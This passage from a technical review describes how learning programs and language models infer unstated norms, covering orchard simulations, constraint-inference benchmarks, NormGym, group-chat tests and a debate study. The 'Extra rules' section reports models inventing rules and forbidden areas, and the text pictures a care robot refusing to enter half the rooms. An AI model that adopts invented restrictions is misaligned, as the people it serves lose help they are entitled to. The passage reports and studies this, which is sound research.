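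The other reason is that the agents avoided some situations without any norm requiring it. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, pollution rarely rose above 55%, so the learner almost never saw anyone move when it was that high and wrongly inferred that moving was then forbidden. This error could do real harm if the cleaner left, because the river would soon become very dirty and the learner's inferred norms would require it to stand still.

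The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. After 300 steps, its average belief in this norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan think the norm was too hard to carry out, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the duty. This resembles the case of the clerk with the broken till, except that here inability hides a duty rather than being mistaken for one. A person watching would probably count the chase as strong evidence that the farmer owed the cleaner something.

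Still, 300 steps is very few. Oldenburg and Tan say that programs that learn norms by trial and error, without a model of the world, need millions. Their learner needs far fewer largely because it starts with a good model of how the other agents plan and a short list of candidate norms that includes the right ones.

### Why the orchard's role duties disappeared

A community keeps its norms only if newcomers learn them before the experienced members leave. To study this, Oldenburg and Tan ran a simulation with six learners, two in each role. Three experienced agents were present at the start to introduce the norms. When a learner reached the end of its lifespan, a newcomer replaced it in the same role, starting with a belief of 0.05 in each norm.

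The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations disappeared, and even lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably preserve them, although learners in the main test had picked up most of them within 300 steps.

One reason is that there were fewer examples to learn from. A newcomer could learn the prohibition from all five other agents, but a cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. Obligations also arise only when something triggers them, whereas an agent can show restraint whenever it passes an apple.

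The other likely reason is that every ten steps, each agent drew a new set of norms to follow, including each norm with a probability equal to its belief in it. An agent that was 80% sure of an obligation would leave it out of about one draw in five and then abandon the job partway through. A job that lasted through three draws would be finished only about half the time. This gave newcomers less evidence of the obligation, so they believed in it less and abandoned it more often. This affects prohibitions less, because each apple an agent leaves alone is evidence even if the agent takes the next one.

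This design may therefore partly cause the loss of obligations. An agent that finished what it had started before drawing again might preserve them much better. But examples would still be scarce, and this should also affect real organisations where only one or two people hold a role.

Oldenburg and Tan also simulated three learners that started with no norms. Each occasionally tried out norms it half believed in, the others took this as evidence that those norms existed, and the group often ended up agreeing on several. Many of these norms had no use, and one of the most common was a ban on moving while facing east. A false inference can therefore become true if everyone makes it and acts on it.

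### From a list of squares to a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's method tests forbidden states and actions one by one, which works on a small grid but not for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Malik and colleagues (2021) used a neural network instead. As Liu, Luo and colleagues describe the method, the network rates how permissible each action is in each situation with a number φ between 0 and 1. The permissibility of a whole course of action is the product of these numbers, so a course of 100 steps, each with a φ of 0.99, scores only 0.37.

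To learn φ, the program first trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible under its current estimate of the rules. It then compares that agent with the demonstrators, raising φ for what the demonstrators do and lowering it for what only the trained agent does. It repeats both steps until the agent behaves like the demonstrators. A penalty on how much it forbids keeps the program from banning everything the demonstrators didn't do.

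Liu, Luo and colleagues built a benchmark to compare such methods. In five tasks, a simulated robot must stay on one side of a line, although it could earn more reward by crossing it. The other two tasks use recordings of motorway traffic, divided into 3,041 scenarios. The program controls one car, which must stay below 40 metres per second in one task and keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. The surrounding traffic comes from the recordings, and the demonstrations come from a trained agent that knows the rule.

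The table shows how often agents broke the true rule after training under the inferred one. The penalty method subtracts a penalty for suspected breaches from the reward. Liu, Luo and colleagues' own method learns a range of plausible values for φ instead of a single number, which makes its agents more cautious.

| Task | Malik and colleagues | Penalty method | Liu, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
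| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 100% | 39% |
| Walker | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 42% | 59% |
| Motorway speed | 31% | 14% | 24% |
| Motorway distance | 41% | 19% | 31% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show a problem that remains. The benchmark measures how an agent behaves under the inferred rule and doesn't compare that rule with the true one, so a rule that forbids far too much can still have a low breach rate. Liu, Luo and colleagues therefore also report the reward. The penalty method looks best on the motorway, but its agents drove badly. On the speed task they earned an average reward of −19 before any breach, while the other methods scored close to zero.

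They also tested what happens when some demonstrators break the rule. In the half-cheetah task, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations included a breach. All the methods did worse as breaches became more common. Malik and colleagues' method held up best, although it also did much worse at 80%. It can tolerate some breaches because φ is a matter of degree, so seeing one driver on the track makes a ban on driving there less likely but doesn't rule it out.

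### Separating a shared rule from different tastes

These methods all assume the program knows what the demonstrators want, and they usually assume all the demonstrators want the same thing, unlike the customers and clerks in a real shop. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its program, MOCI, receives a mixed set of routes from people with different preferences and has to infer both what each person prefers and the rule they all follow.

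In their test, walkers cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Some prefer grass and others prefer rocks, but none may enter the water. The program gets ten routes from each kind of walker, shuffled and unlabeled. It estimates how likely each route is to come from each kind of walker, then updates its estimate of each group's preferences to fit the routes that probably belong to that group. Next, it forbids any unvisited squares whose removal makes the whole set of routes sufficiently more probable. It repeats these steps several times.

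On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues'. If a program labels each square as either forbidden or allowed, this error is the share of squares it gets wrong, so 0.027 is less than one square out of 25 and 0.25 is about six.

A further test by Shah and colleagues suggests that this is not strong evidence for separating tastes from rules. When they ran MOCI with one set of tastes for everyone, it recovered the rule almost as well. Precision fell from 0.87 to 0.86, and recall from 0.96 to 0.94. Most of MOCI's advantage over the older methods must therefore come from something else, perhaps from learning rewards from the routes. Separating the two groups might matter more if their tastes differed in a way that could be mistaken for a rule, as when most drivers on a road happen to hate bumps.

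MOCI also marked some dry squares as forbidden because neither kind of walker had any reason to go there. It can distinguish tastes from rules only where tastes differ. If every walker hated getting their feet wet, they would all avoid the water even without a rule. MOCI inferred both that water was forbidden and that both groups disliked it. The user must say in advance how many kinds of walker there are, and MOCI can't represent a rule that people occasionally break.

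### Learning a rule without breaking it

In Malik and colleagues' loop, the agent that the program trains keeps breaking the rule while the program is still learning it. This does no harm in a simulation but could be disastrous for a real vehicle. Some methods avoid this by learning from a fixed set of recordings, but the recordings usually include unsafe behaviour that somebody had to produce.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only demonstrations that obey the rule. Their program first learns from the demonstrations how the robot's body responds to commands. It then uses this model to simulate small changes to the demonstrator's actions and calculate how much reward each would have earned. If a change would have earned more than the original actions, the program treats the resulting behaviour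 as probably forbidden.

The reasoning is the same as in Chou and colleagues' 2018 method, but the program also uses a mathematical test of optimality, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Roughly, these require that wherever the demonstrator could still gain by going further, some constraint is stopping it.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the inferred forbidden area overlapped with the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also learns from unsafe recordings. For this comparison, they set each method's forbidden area to the 15% of positions it rated most dangerous. The scores therefore measure how well a method locates the forbidden area, but not whether it can estimate the area's size.

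On five simulated robots, agents trained with the new method broke the rule 35% to 97% less often than those trained with ICSDICE. On an ant-like robot, they averaged 2.8 breaches per 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE, although the ICSDICE results varied widely from run to run. To learn the rule, ICSDICE also used 200,000 recorded steps of less skilled and possibly unsafe behaviour, which the new method didn't need.

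These results are good, but they depend on knowing the reward. The method looks for forbidden behaviour wherever the demonstrator seems to have missed an opportunity, so it can infer a false rule if its model omits a reward, such as the charging station on the driver's main road, or if the demonstrator isn't very good at the task.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the program the rule's form and left one number to find, it needed only a single demonstration. It placed the forbidden line at −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant, when the true position was −3 for both. The researchers found signs that the ant's demonstration was further from optimal.

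The correct answer isn't always obvious. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on a proof that an ideal program of this kind recovers both the states that count as failure and every state from which failure has become unavoidable. If the rule is not to hit a wall, for example, an expert driver will also avoid being one metre from the wall at high speed. A program that learns to avoid this too has learned something useful, but what it has learned depends partly on the car's brakes. In a car with better brakes, it would be too cautious, even though the rule hadn't changed.

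### Agents that affect each other

Most research on constraint inference deals with one agent at a time. A 2024 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues lists 18 main methods or groups of methods and classifies only four as multi-agent. Yet people often learn about a hidden constraint from someone they are working with, as when one of two people carrying a sofa suddenly slows down.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, study this case with robots that carry furniture together. One robot knows about an obstacle and the other doesn't, and they can't communicate. Each robot has a safety filter, which changes an intended movement as little as possible to keep the robot safe. For a round obstacle, the filter uses

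h = (distance to the centre)² − (radius)²

and requires that h after the next step is at least (1 − γ) times its current value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is 5 metres from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. It intends to move 2 metres straight towards the centre, and γ is 0.5. Then h is 25 − 1 = 24, and it must be at least 12 after the step. The robot therefore has to stay at least 3.61 metres from the centre, so it moves only 1.39 metres instead of the 2 metres its partner expected. From the direction of the change, the partner can infer that the obstacle is straight ahead. It can then solve the filter's equation backwards to find that the centre is exactly 5 metres from where the robot started.

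One step is enough here because the partner already knows where the other robot intended to go, the shape and size of the obstacle, and how the filter works. Even so, it learns nothing if the filter doesn't intervene. If the robot had intended to move only 1 metre, h would have been 15 after the step, well above the limit, and the obstacle would not have affected its movement.

The inference is harder when the robots must also stay a certain distance apart to hold the furniture. A robot may then shorten its step because of the obstacle, its partner, or both. Nguyen and colleagues first check whether the partner alone explains the change. If both constraints are active, there is one more unknown than equations, so the program returns a solution close to an initial guess that attributes the whole change to the obstacle. This default is sensible, but it makes the answer depend partly on the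 guess.

Interaction also makes it easy to mistake a rule for a preference. Suppose two robots must keep a safe distance from each other, and they settle into an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. According to *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), if a shared constraint like this is linear, the same behaviour is also an equilibrium of a game that replaces the constraint with an additional cost for each robot. An observer who sees only this behaviour can't tell whether the robots are obeying a rule or dislike being close.

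### What each program knows at the start

The norm-learning programs and the constraint-inference programs solve different versions of the problem, and the difference lies mostly in what their designers provide.

| Method | Possible rules | Rewards | Breaches | Agents observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oren and Meneguzzi | Any task or state in a known plan library | Not used in comparing plans | Second version counts them | One or more, who don't interfere with each other |
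| Oldenburg and Tan | A list of 68 | Known | Make a norm less likely | Three, with different roles |
| Malik and colleagues | Whatever a neural network can represent | Known | Tolerates some | One |
| Shah and colleagues | Any square nobody visited | Learned, for a known number of types | Assumes none | Two types, acting separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whatever a neural network can represent | Known | Assumes none | One |
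| Nguyen and colleagues | An obstacle of known shape in an unknown place | Intended movement known | Assumes none | A team |

The norm-learning programs can find obligations, and Oldenburg and Tan's can also find duties that come with a role. The constraint-inference programs look only for forbidden states and actions. In principle, they could treat an obligation as a ban on missing its deadline, but only if their description of each situation included how long ago the trigger occurred. Without that information, they would interpret a cleaner's trip to the river as a poor way to collect apples.

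The programs that use neural networks have the advantage that nobody needs to write down the possible rules. Oldenburg and Tan's learner could succeed only because the five real norms were among its 68 candidates. A longer list could cover more communities, but it would probably also lead to more false norms, and the learner already accepted about nine with this one. Allowing norms to explain each other away should help with the false norms that overlap. Ruling out the accidental ones, such as the ban on moving beside a dirty river, would still require evidence from situations the agents normally avoid.

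Nearly all the programs must be given the agents' goals, which are the hardest thing to provide outside a simulation. Shah and colleagues show that a program can learn these goals together with the rule, at least on a small grid with well-behaved walkers. To work out the shop's refund policy, a program would need to combine this with Oldenburg and Tan's roles and tolerance of breaches, since clerks differ in how willing they are to help and sometimes make exceptions.

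A duty owed to one particular person is even harder to recover. Most of these programs look for a rule that holds all the time, or whenever someone has a certain role, so they would average the driver's trips with and without his passenger. Oren and Meneguzzi's format could express his duty as a norm that applies only while he is carrying a passenger, provided that the plan library treats this as a separate task. Someone would therefore have to anticipate the passenger's relevance before the program could discover the driver's duty to her.

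## Language models as newcomers to a community with an unknown rule

Unlike Oldenburg and Tan's learner, a language model doesn't need a list of candidate rules. But as with the littering story, a test with familiar norms couldn't show whether the model had discovered them or already knew them.

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test norm discovery alone. A language model plays a newcomer with errands to run in a small simulated community that enforces one norm. The model must infer the norm from how the residents move and which moves lead to a penalty.

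### Fifty norms that nobody could guess

NormGym's 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, and real norms are often arbitrary too. A model that has read about cafés will expect people to queue, but it can't know from its reading that this café's queue must bend two steps to the left. If the model reliably follows such a norm, it has almost certainly learned it from the community.

The norms belong to four families, which differ in what a newcomer has to keep track of:

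| Family | Number of norms | Example | What decides whether a move is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door | Where the agent goes |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | When or how the agent moves |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs two steps left from the counter, then straight away from it | Where the other agents are |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents in orange leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right door | Who is using what, or which group the agent belongs to |

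Many norms are close variants of each other, so a rough idea of the norm is often not enough. For example, nine of the 50 norms concern which door to leave by. A newcomer that has noticed that residents care about doors still has to find out which door is forbidden, and to whom.

### How the test works

The community has six to ten agents on a grid at a time, including the newcomer. Each agent wears orange, green or blue to show its social group. At each step, an agent can move one square in any of four directions or wait. The newcomer has two errands, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each errand and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm, so one breach cancels the points from both errands.

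The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a café. All but one of the residents know the norm and follow it. The other plans its route as if there were no norm, so the newcomer can see it broken. At every step, the model receives a picture of the café and a text listing everyone's position. It replies with its reasoning, its next move, its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. When it finishes its errands, another newcomer with the same memory takes its place, so the model can make several visits.

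The instructions say that a social norm may apply and that the aim at this stage is to infer it, so the test doesn't show whether a model would think to look for a norm without being told.

After 200 steps, the model can no longer revise its guess. It then takes three tests in the same café and three in a different place, such as a bank or a library, with new starting positions and errands. It sees its latest guess in every test. Each test ends when the newcomer has finished both errands or after 100 steps. Fifty norms with six tests each make 300 tests per model.

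Task success gives half a point for each errand. Joint success, the main measure, requires the newcomer to finish both errands without a breach.

### Scores by model and family

The table shows joint success in the café as a percentage. The last column shows the overall result for the unfamiliar layouts. Claude Opus 5 is Anthropic's model and Gemini 3.1 Pro is Google's.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new layouts |
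|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

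The best model therefore passed slightly more than half of the tests. Opus 5 usually finished its errands (95.7% task success), so most of its failures must have been breaches. The two strongest models did nearly as well in new places as in the café, which suggests that when they found a norm, it was usually in a form that applied elsewhere.

Results differ greatly between families of norms, which the overall scores don't show. Opus 5 passed about three times as many queueing tests as GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse on allocation. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none of the procedure tests. Many of the procedure norms concern timing, such as moving only on even-numbered turns, which no single picture can show.

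The 11-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it looks. Each model learned each norm only once, and all the tests for that norm used the same guess, so the 150 café tests are closer to 50 independent trials than to 150. A few lucky or unlucky learning runs could account for much of the gap.

The four small open-weight models often failed at the errands themselves, with task success in the café ranging from 3.0% to 49.7%. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about whether they can learn norms.

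### What the control conditions show

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, eliminating about five-sixths of its failures. Queueing improved most, from 20.8% to 91.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol could stand in a zigzag queue when told the shape, but usually failed to work it out on its own.

This is the best evidence that the difficulty is in finding the norm, but it applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models didn't take the tests with the norm stated. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures could come from trouble following a timing rule that it had correctly inferred.

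Two scripted planners show that the tests are fair. One is programmed with the norm and passes every test, so a permitted route always exists. The other ignores the norm and finishes every errand but never passes a test.

Li and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, programs that learn by trial and error which moves earn the most reward. Each norm had its own network, trained for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Joint success in the café was only 8.0% and 12.7% for the two versions, which differed in whether breaches and collisions were penalized. Without the penalties, the networks learned to finish almost all their errands. With them, the networks waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing but wait. They had mostly learned that moving could bring penalties, without learning which moves were forbidden.

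### The human score

The human score of 88.0% counts only the best performance on each norm, so it is not an average over all participants. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people and gave each of them two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. They used the best performance because they wanted to check that people can solve the tests.

The best of four attempts can be much better than a typical one. If each attempt independently had a 41% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 88% of the time. The real average could be higher than 41%, but the published score doesn't show that a typical person does better than Opus 5. For a fair comparison, we would need either the average human score or each model's best result from four learning runs.

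### How the models' beliefs changed

The models wrote down a guess at every step, so Li and colleagues could follow their learning. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate all 70,000 guesses from 1, for an unrelated rule, to 7, for a paraphrase of the true norm. To check these ratings, they showed 30 people a sample of 300. The people agreed with about 70% of the ratings and disagreed with 14%. But they saw GPT-5.6 Sol's rating and reasons before giving their own view, which probably increased agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated its own guesses along with those of the other models.

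The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although they were far from perfect. The models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties for the remaining 150 steps, so they still had evidence to learn from.

The models improved their guesses most after their own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after seeing other agents comply. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

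Compliance can be very informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that residents with no rule to follow would use each of three doors equally often, and that a newcomer sees six residents in a row leave by the left one. The probability of this is 1 if everyone must use the left door, 1 in 64 if the only rule is that nobody may use the right door, and 1 in 729 if there is no rule. The six exits favour the first rule over the second by 64 to 1, even though nobody was penalised. Seeing someone penalised for using the right door wouldn't help the newcomer choose between these two rules, because both forbid it. The Bayesian learner in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard gained most of its evidence from agents that complied.

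Still, some of the difference between the three sources would be reasonable even for an ideal observer. Residents comply with the norm far more often than they break it, so each compliant move should usually change the observer's belief only a little.

The test also presents the model's own breaches more prominently than other agents' breaches. When the model breaks the norm, its next prompt includes this in the text. Its memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it was penalised. When another agent breaks the norm, a red X appears in one picture, and the memory doesn't record it unless the model mentioned it in its reasoning. A model that learns more from its own penalties may therefore do so only because that evidence is easier to read and stays in memory longer. Li and colleagues could test this by describing everyone's penalties in the text and storing them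 in the same way.

### The 173 moves that changed nothing

One run is hard to explain by the format alone. At step 40, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. On an 11-by-15 grid with several other agents, this would have ruled out much of the floor. By step 96, it had seen other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it revised the belief only when it was penalised for a move of its own.

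In NormGym every breach leads to a penalty, so a single unpunished move refutes the belief. The model may not have been sure of this, but even if it had assumed that the community overlooks 90% of breaches, the chance of seeing 173 in a row go unpunished would have been about 1 in 80 million.

The short memory doesn't excuse the error either. The model never had all 173 moves in memory at once, but they came at about three per step, so the last ten steps would typically have included about 30, which should have been plenty.

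A false prohibition is especially hard to unlearn through one's own experience. A newcomer that believes it must keep away from other groups will try to do so, and so won't find out that approaching them is harmless. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, which *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes. People proposed sets of three numbers and heard whether each set fitted a hidden rule. Only 6 of 29 got the rule right the first time they announced it, and those who more often tried sets that contradicted their own guess tended to find it sooner. In NormGym, trying a move that contradicts one's guess risks a penalty of 20 points. The residents make such moves all the time, so watching them is the safest way for a newcomer to find out that a suspected rule doesn't exist.

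### Extra rules in the final guesses

The models' final guesses often included rules that the community didn't have. Li and colleagues split each guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of Opus 5's rules, 43% were invented and 29% only repeated its instructions, such as avoiding collisions. For one queueing norm, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct.

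Opus 5 nevertheless had the higher joint success, because that measure penalises an invented rule only if it stops the newcomer from finishing its errands or leads it into a breach. A newcomer can avoid a harmless corner of the café for the whole test and still pass. Joint success therefore resembles the orchard learner's recall more than its precision. The extra caution could matter more in a real workplace, where a care robot that refused to enter half the rooms would break few rules but give residents little help.

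Some invented rules may come from habits that the community doesn't enforce. Li and colleagues tested this separately by adding an irrelevant habit to the residents' behaviour. *Reading the Room* studies the same problem in a community of debating models.

### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept the other 17 for testing. They trained a separate copy for each family of norms, so each copy was tested on new norms from the family it was trained on.

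They compared four kinds of exercise. In the first, the model read the record of an episode and picked the norm from a list. In the second, it chose a good permitted move. In the third, it judged whether another agent's move would break the norm. The fourth combined the second and third. The model received a reward for each correct answer, and training made it more likely to give such answers.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise before training | After training | Joint success with the held-out norms |
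|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose and judge | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model got much better at every exercise, even with norms it hadn't trained on, but little of this carried over to the full test, where the best result was 7 passes out of 51 (13.7%). Training also didn't make the model learn more from other agents. It still hardly revised its guesses after watching them break or follow the norm.

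This is surprising for the model that trained on both choosing and judging, since it could tell whether another agent's move was a breach 84% of the time. One possible reason is that the exercises gave it the history of the episode so far, including all agents' penalties, while in the full test it had only its ten-step memory and the current picture. It may have learned to use a complete record without learning to build one as it went.

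The comparison between exercises is also slightly uneven. The model learned to imitate successful runs by other language models before training on any exercise that involved picking norms or choosing moves. The copy trained only to judge moves skipped this step, which may be why it scored the same as the untrained model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which exercise works best. It also used a single small model, and a larger one might transfer more of what it learned.

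### Learning from compliance in group chats

Language models can sometimes learn a norm only from seeing others follow it. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) showed models group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy. Each chat has 20 to 34 messages. Two or three of them demonstrate the norm, and nobody is sanctioned. The model then writes the next message, and a judge decides whether it fits the norm.

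Without a hint, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the 38 chats, and the other seven models did so in less than 37%. When the prompt mentioned a possible repeated pattern or norm, Claude Fable 5's rate rose to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. The hint helped most of the others much less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained less than 3 percentage points, and Mistral Medium 3.1 lost more than 10.

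Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested in NormGym, where it passed only 24.0% of the café tests even though it was prompted to look for a norm. The difference is probably due to the tasks. In a chat, the model can reread every message, and the norm concerns writing, which language models do best. The chat norms are also ones that a real group of friends might have. In the café, the evidence is spread over 200 pictures, most of which the model can no longer see when it decides.

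Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge in the chat experiment, so it may have favoured its own replies. Winiarek and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and found the same overall pattern. With only 38 chats, the exact scores are uncertain, but gains of 34 and 47 points are too large to be noise. Some language models can learn from compliance when the relevant examples are in plain view and it is clear that they should look for them, so it seems wrong to conclude from NormGym that language models can't.

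### When sanctions are harder to read

NormGym simplifies the evidence in ways that mostly help the newcomer. Every breach brings an immediate, public penalty, and nobody is penalised by mistake. The residents follow a script, and there is only one norm, which never changes. In a real café, a breach may draw only a raised eyebrow ten minutes later, and the newcomer would have to work out what it was for.

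Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested models with less obvious sanctions. Their newcomer joins a live group chat without knowing that it has a norm, and the other members, played by a language model, react when the newcomer breaks it. They ran 1,000 chats for each of six models and counted how often the newcomer backed down within three turns of a sanction, for example by apologising or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 84.3% of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%, while the four open-weight models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%.

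Across all the models, the newcomer backed down after 80.4% of direct criticisms but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. A red X is even more direct than open criticism, so NormGym's scores may overstate how well the same models would do among people who express disapproval through irony.

A model can back down and apologise without knowing what it did wrong, so Jacniacki and Bilski also checked whether newcomers that had seen more examples of the norm before their first breach broke it less often afterwards. This held for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.24, but not for the open-weight models. The result suggests that the two stronger models learned something from the examples, but it could also arise without learning. If a norm happens to suit a model's usual style, the first breach will tend to come late, after many examples, and later breaches will be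 rare too.

A model's habits from training can also make it slow to adopt a community's norm, even if it is good at reading sanctions. All six models broke norms that called for formal address much more often than norms that called for first names. On average, they complied with formal-address norms 64.3% of the time and first-name norms 99.3% of the time.

### Newer models and better memory

Li and colleagues tested NormGym on models that already have successors, and they tested neither Claude Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The nearest evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goals. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. It typically wrote down how each game worked as compact logical rules and used them to plan.

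Its score depended heavily on the software that connected it to the games. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had saved, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning.

NormGym gave all its language models the same design, with a ten-step memory and a new guess at every step. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a better memory alone could raise the scores considerably, perhaps even for the models Li and colleagues tested. A newcomer could record every move it saw in a table, along with whether a penalty followed, and check each new guess against it. With such a table, GPT-5.6 Sol could have rejected its belief about other social groups at step 41.

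But success at these games doesn't guarantee success in a community. The player is alone and can find out what an action does by trying it. This is closest to learning from one's own breaches, which the models in NormGym were already best at. A newcomer to a community that tried everything once would break most of the rules while learning them. NormGym's measure of joint success allows for this by ignoring any breaches in the first 200 steps. In a hospital or a care home, the newcomer would have to learn mainly by watching, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether GPT-6 Astra can do that.

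## Whether language models tell an enforced rule from a habit

Members of a community have habits as well as norms. In a shop that forbids late refunds, one clerk may hum while he works, and all the clerks may happen to use the back stairs. A new clerk should copy only the refusal of late refunds, because nobody would mind if he worked in silence or took the lift. To do this, he has to work out which behaviours the other clerks enforce, a task called the attribution problem.

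A personal habit is easier to tell from a rule than a shared one. If one clerk hums, the new clerk can see that the others don't and that nobody tells them off for not humming. A habit that everyone shares, such as taking the back stairs, looks just like a norm until someone departs from it. The new clerk can learn that the back stairs are optional only if somebody, perhaps he himself, takes the lift and nothing happens.

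### A debate that answers only some messages

In *Reading the Room*, Andrea Wynn and colleagues test whether language models can solve the attribution problem. Their newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. It discusses 50 hard multiple-choice exam questions with two community members, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. All three answer each question, then revise their answers over three rounds.

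The members follow a norm about wording or format. If the newcomer's latest message also follows it, they share their answers and reasoning, which helps the newcomer get more questions right. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The newcomer spends some rounds just watching the members talk. It always watches at the beginning, but the chance that it watches falls to zero by the last question.

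Of the 48 norms, 38 concern ordinary features of a text, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 50 words or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten use invented words, such as beginning a message with "gramblix" or replacing every "and" with "drendal". As in NormGym, the norms are arbitrary, though a model may follow some by accident. The norm newcomers followed most often, at 66%, was to write at least three paragraphs, which many models do anyway.

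The refusal is deliberately uninformative because people often enforce norms by ignoring or excluding someone without explaining why. A 150-word message has many features, and "No response." doesn't show which one was wrong or missing. The members always comply, so the newcomer never sees anyone else refused.

### Four ways to edit the newcomer's message

In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt contains a record of its last ten debates, and the newcomer has to work out the rest itself. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when Wynn and colleagues used Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%.

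They then added a separate component, called a normative module, which edits the newcomer's message before the members see it. They tried four designs:

| Module | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Transcripts of the members' discussions | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in the transcripts |
| Infer and edit | Transcripts of the members' discussions | States the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to follow it |
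| Theory of mind | The members' messages and the newcomer's | Estimates what each member thinks the norm is and how strongly they enforce it, forms its own view, then edits |
| Contrastive | The members' messages and newcomer messages that they refused | Looks for a rule that the members follow and the refused messages break, then edits |

A language model runs each module, and the choice of model greatly affected how often newcomers followed the norm. The average across modules was 69% with Google's Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct edit was the best module, averaging 61%. Infer and edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong guess at the norm spoils every later edit. If all combinations count equally, these figures imply that the theory-of-mind and contrastive modules together averaged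 about 48%.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory isn't enough and that a newcomer needs some explicit mechanism for learning norms. However, every module's prompt also mentions norms or includes an instruction to write like the others, while the simple version's prompt only includes encouragement to debate and to find constructive ways to restart a stalled discussion. A hint alone greatly helped some models in the group chats with unstated norms, so a fairer baseline would include one too.

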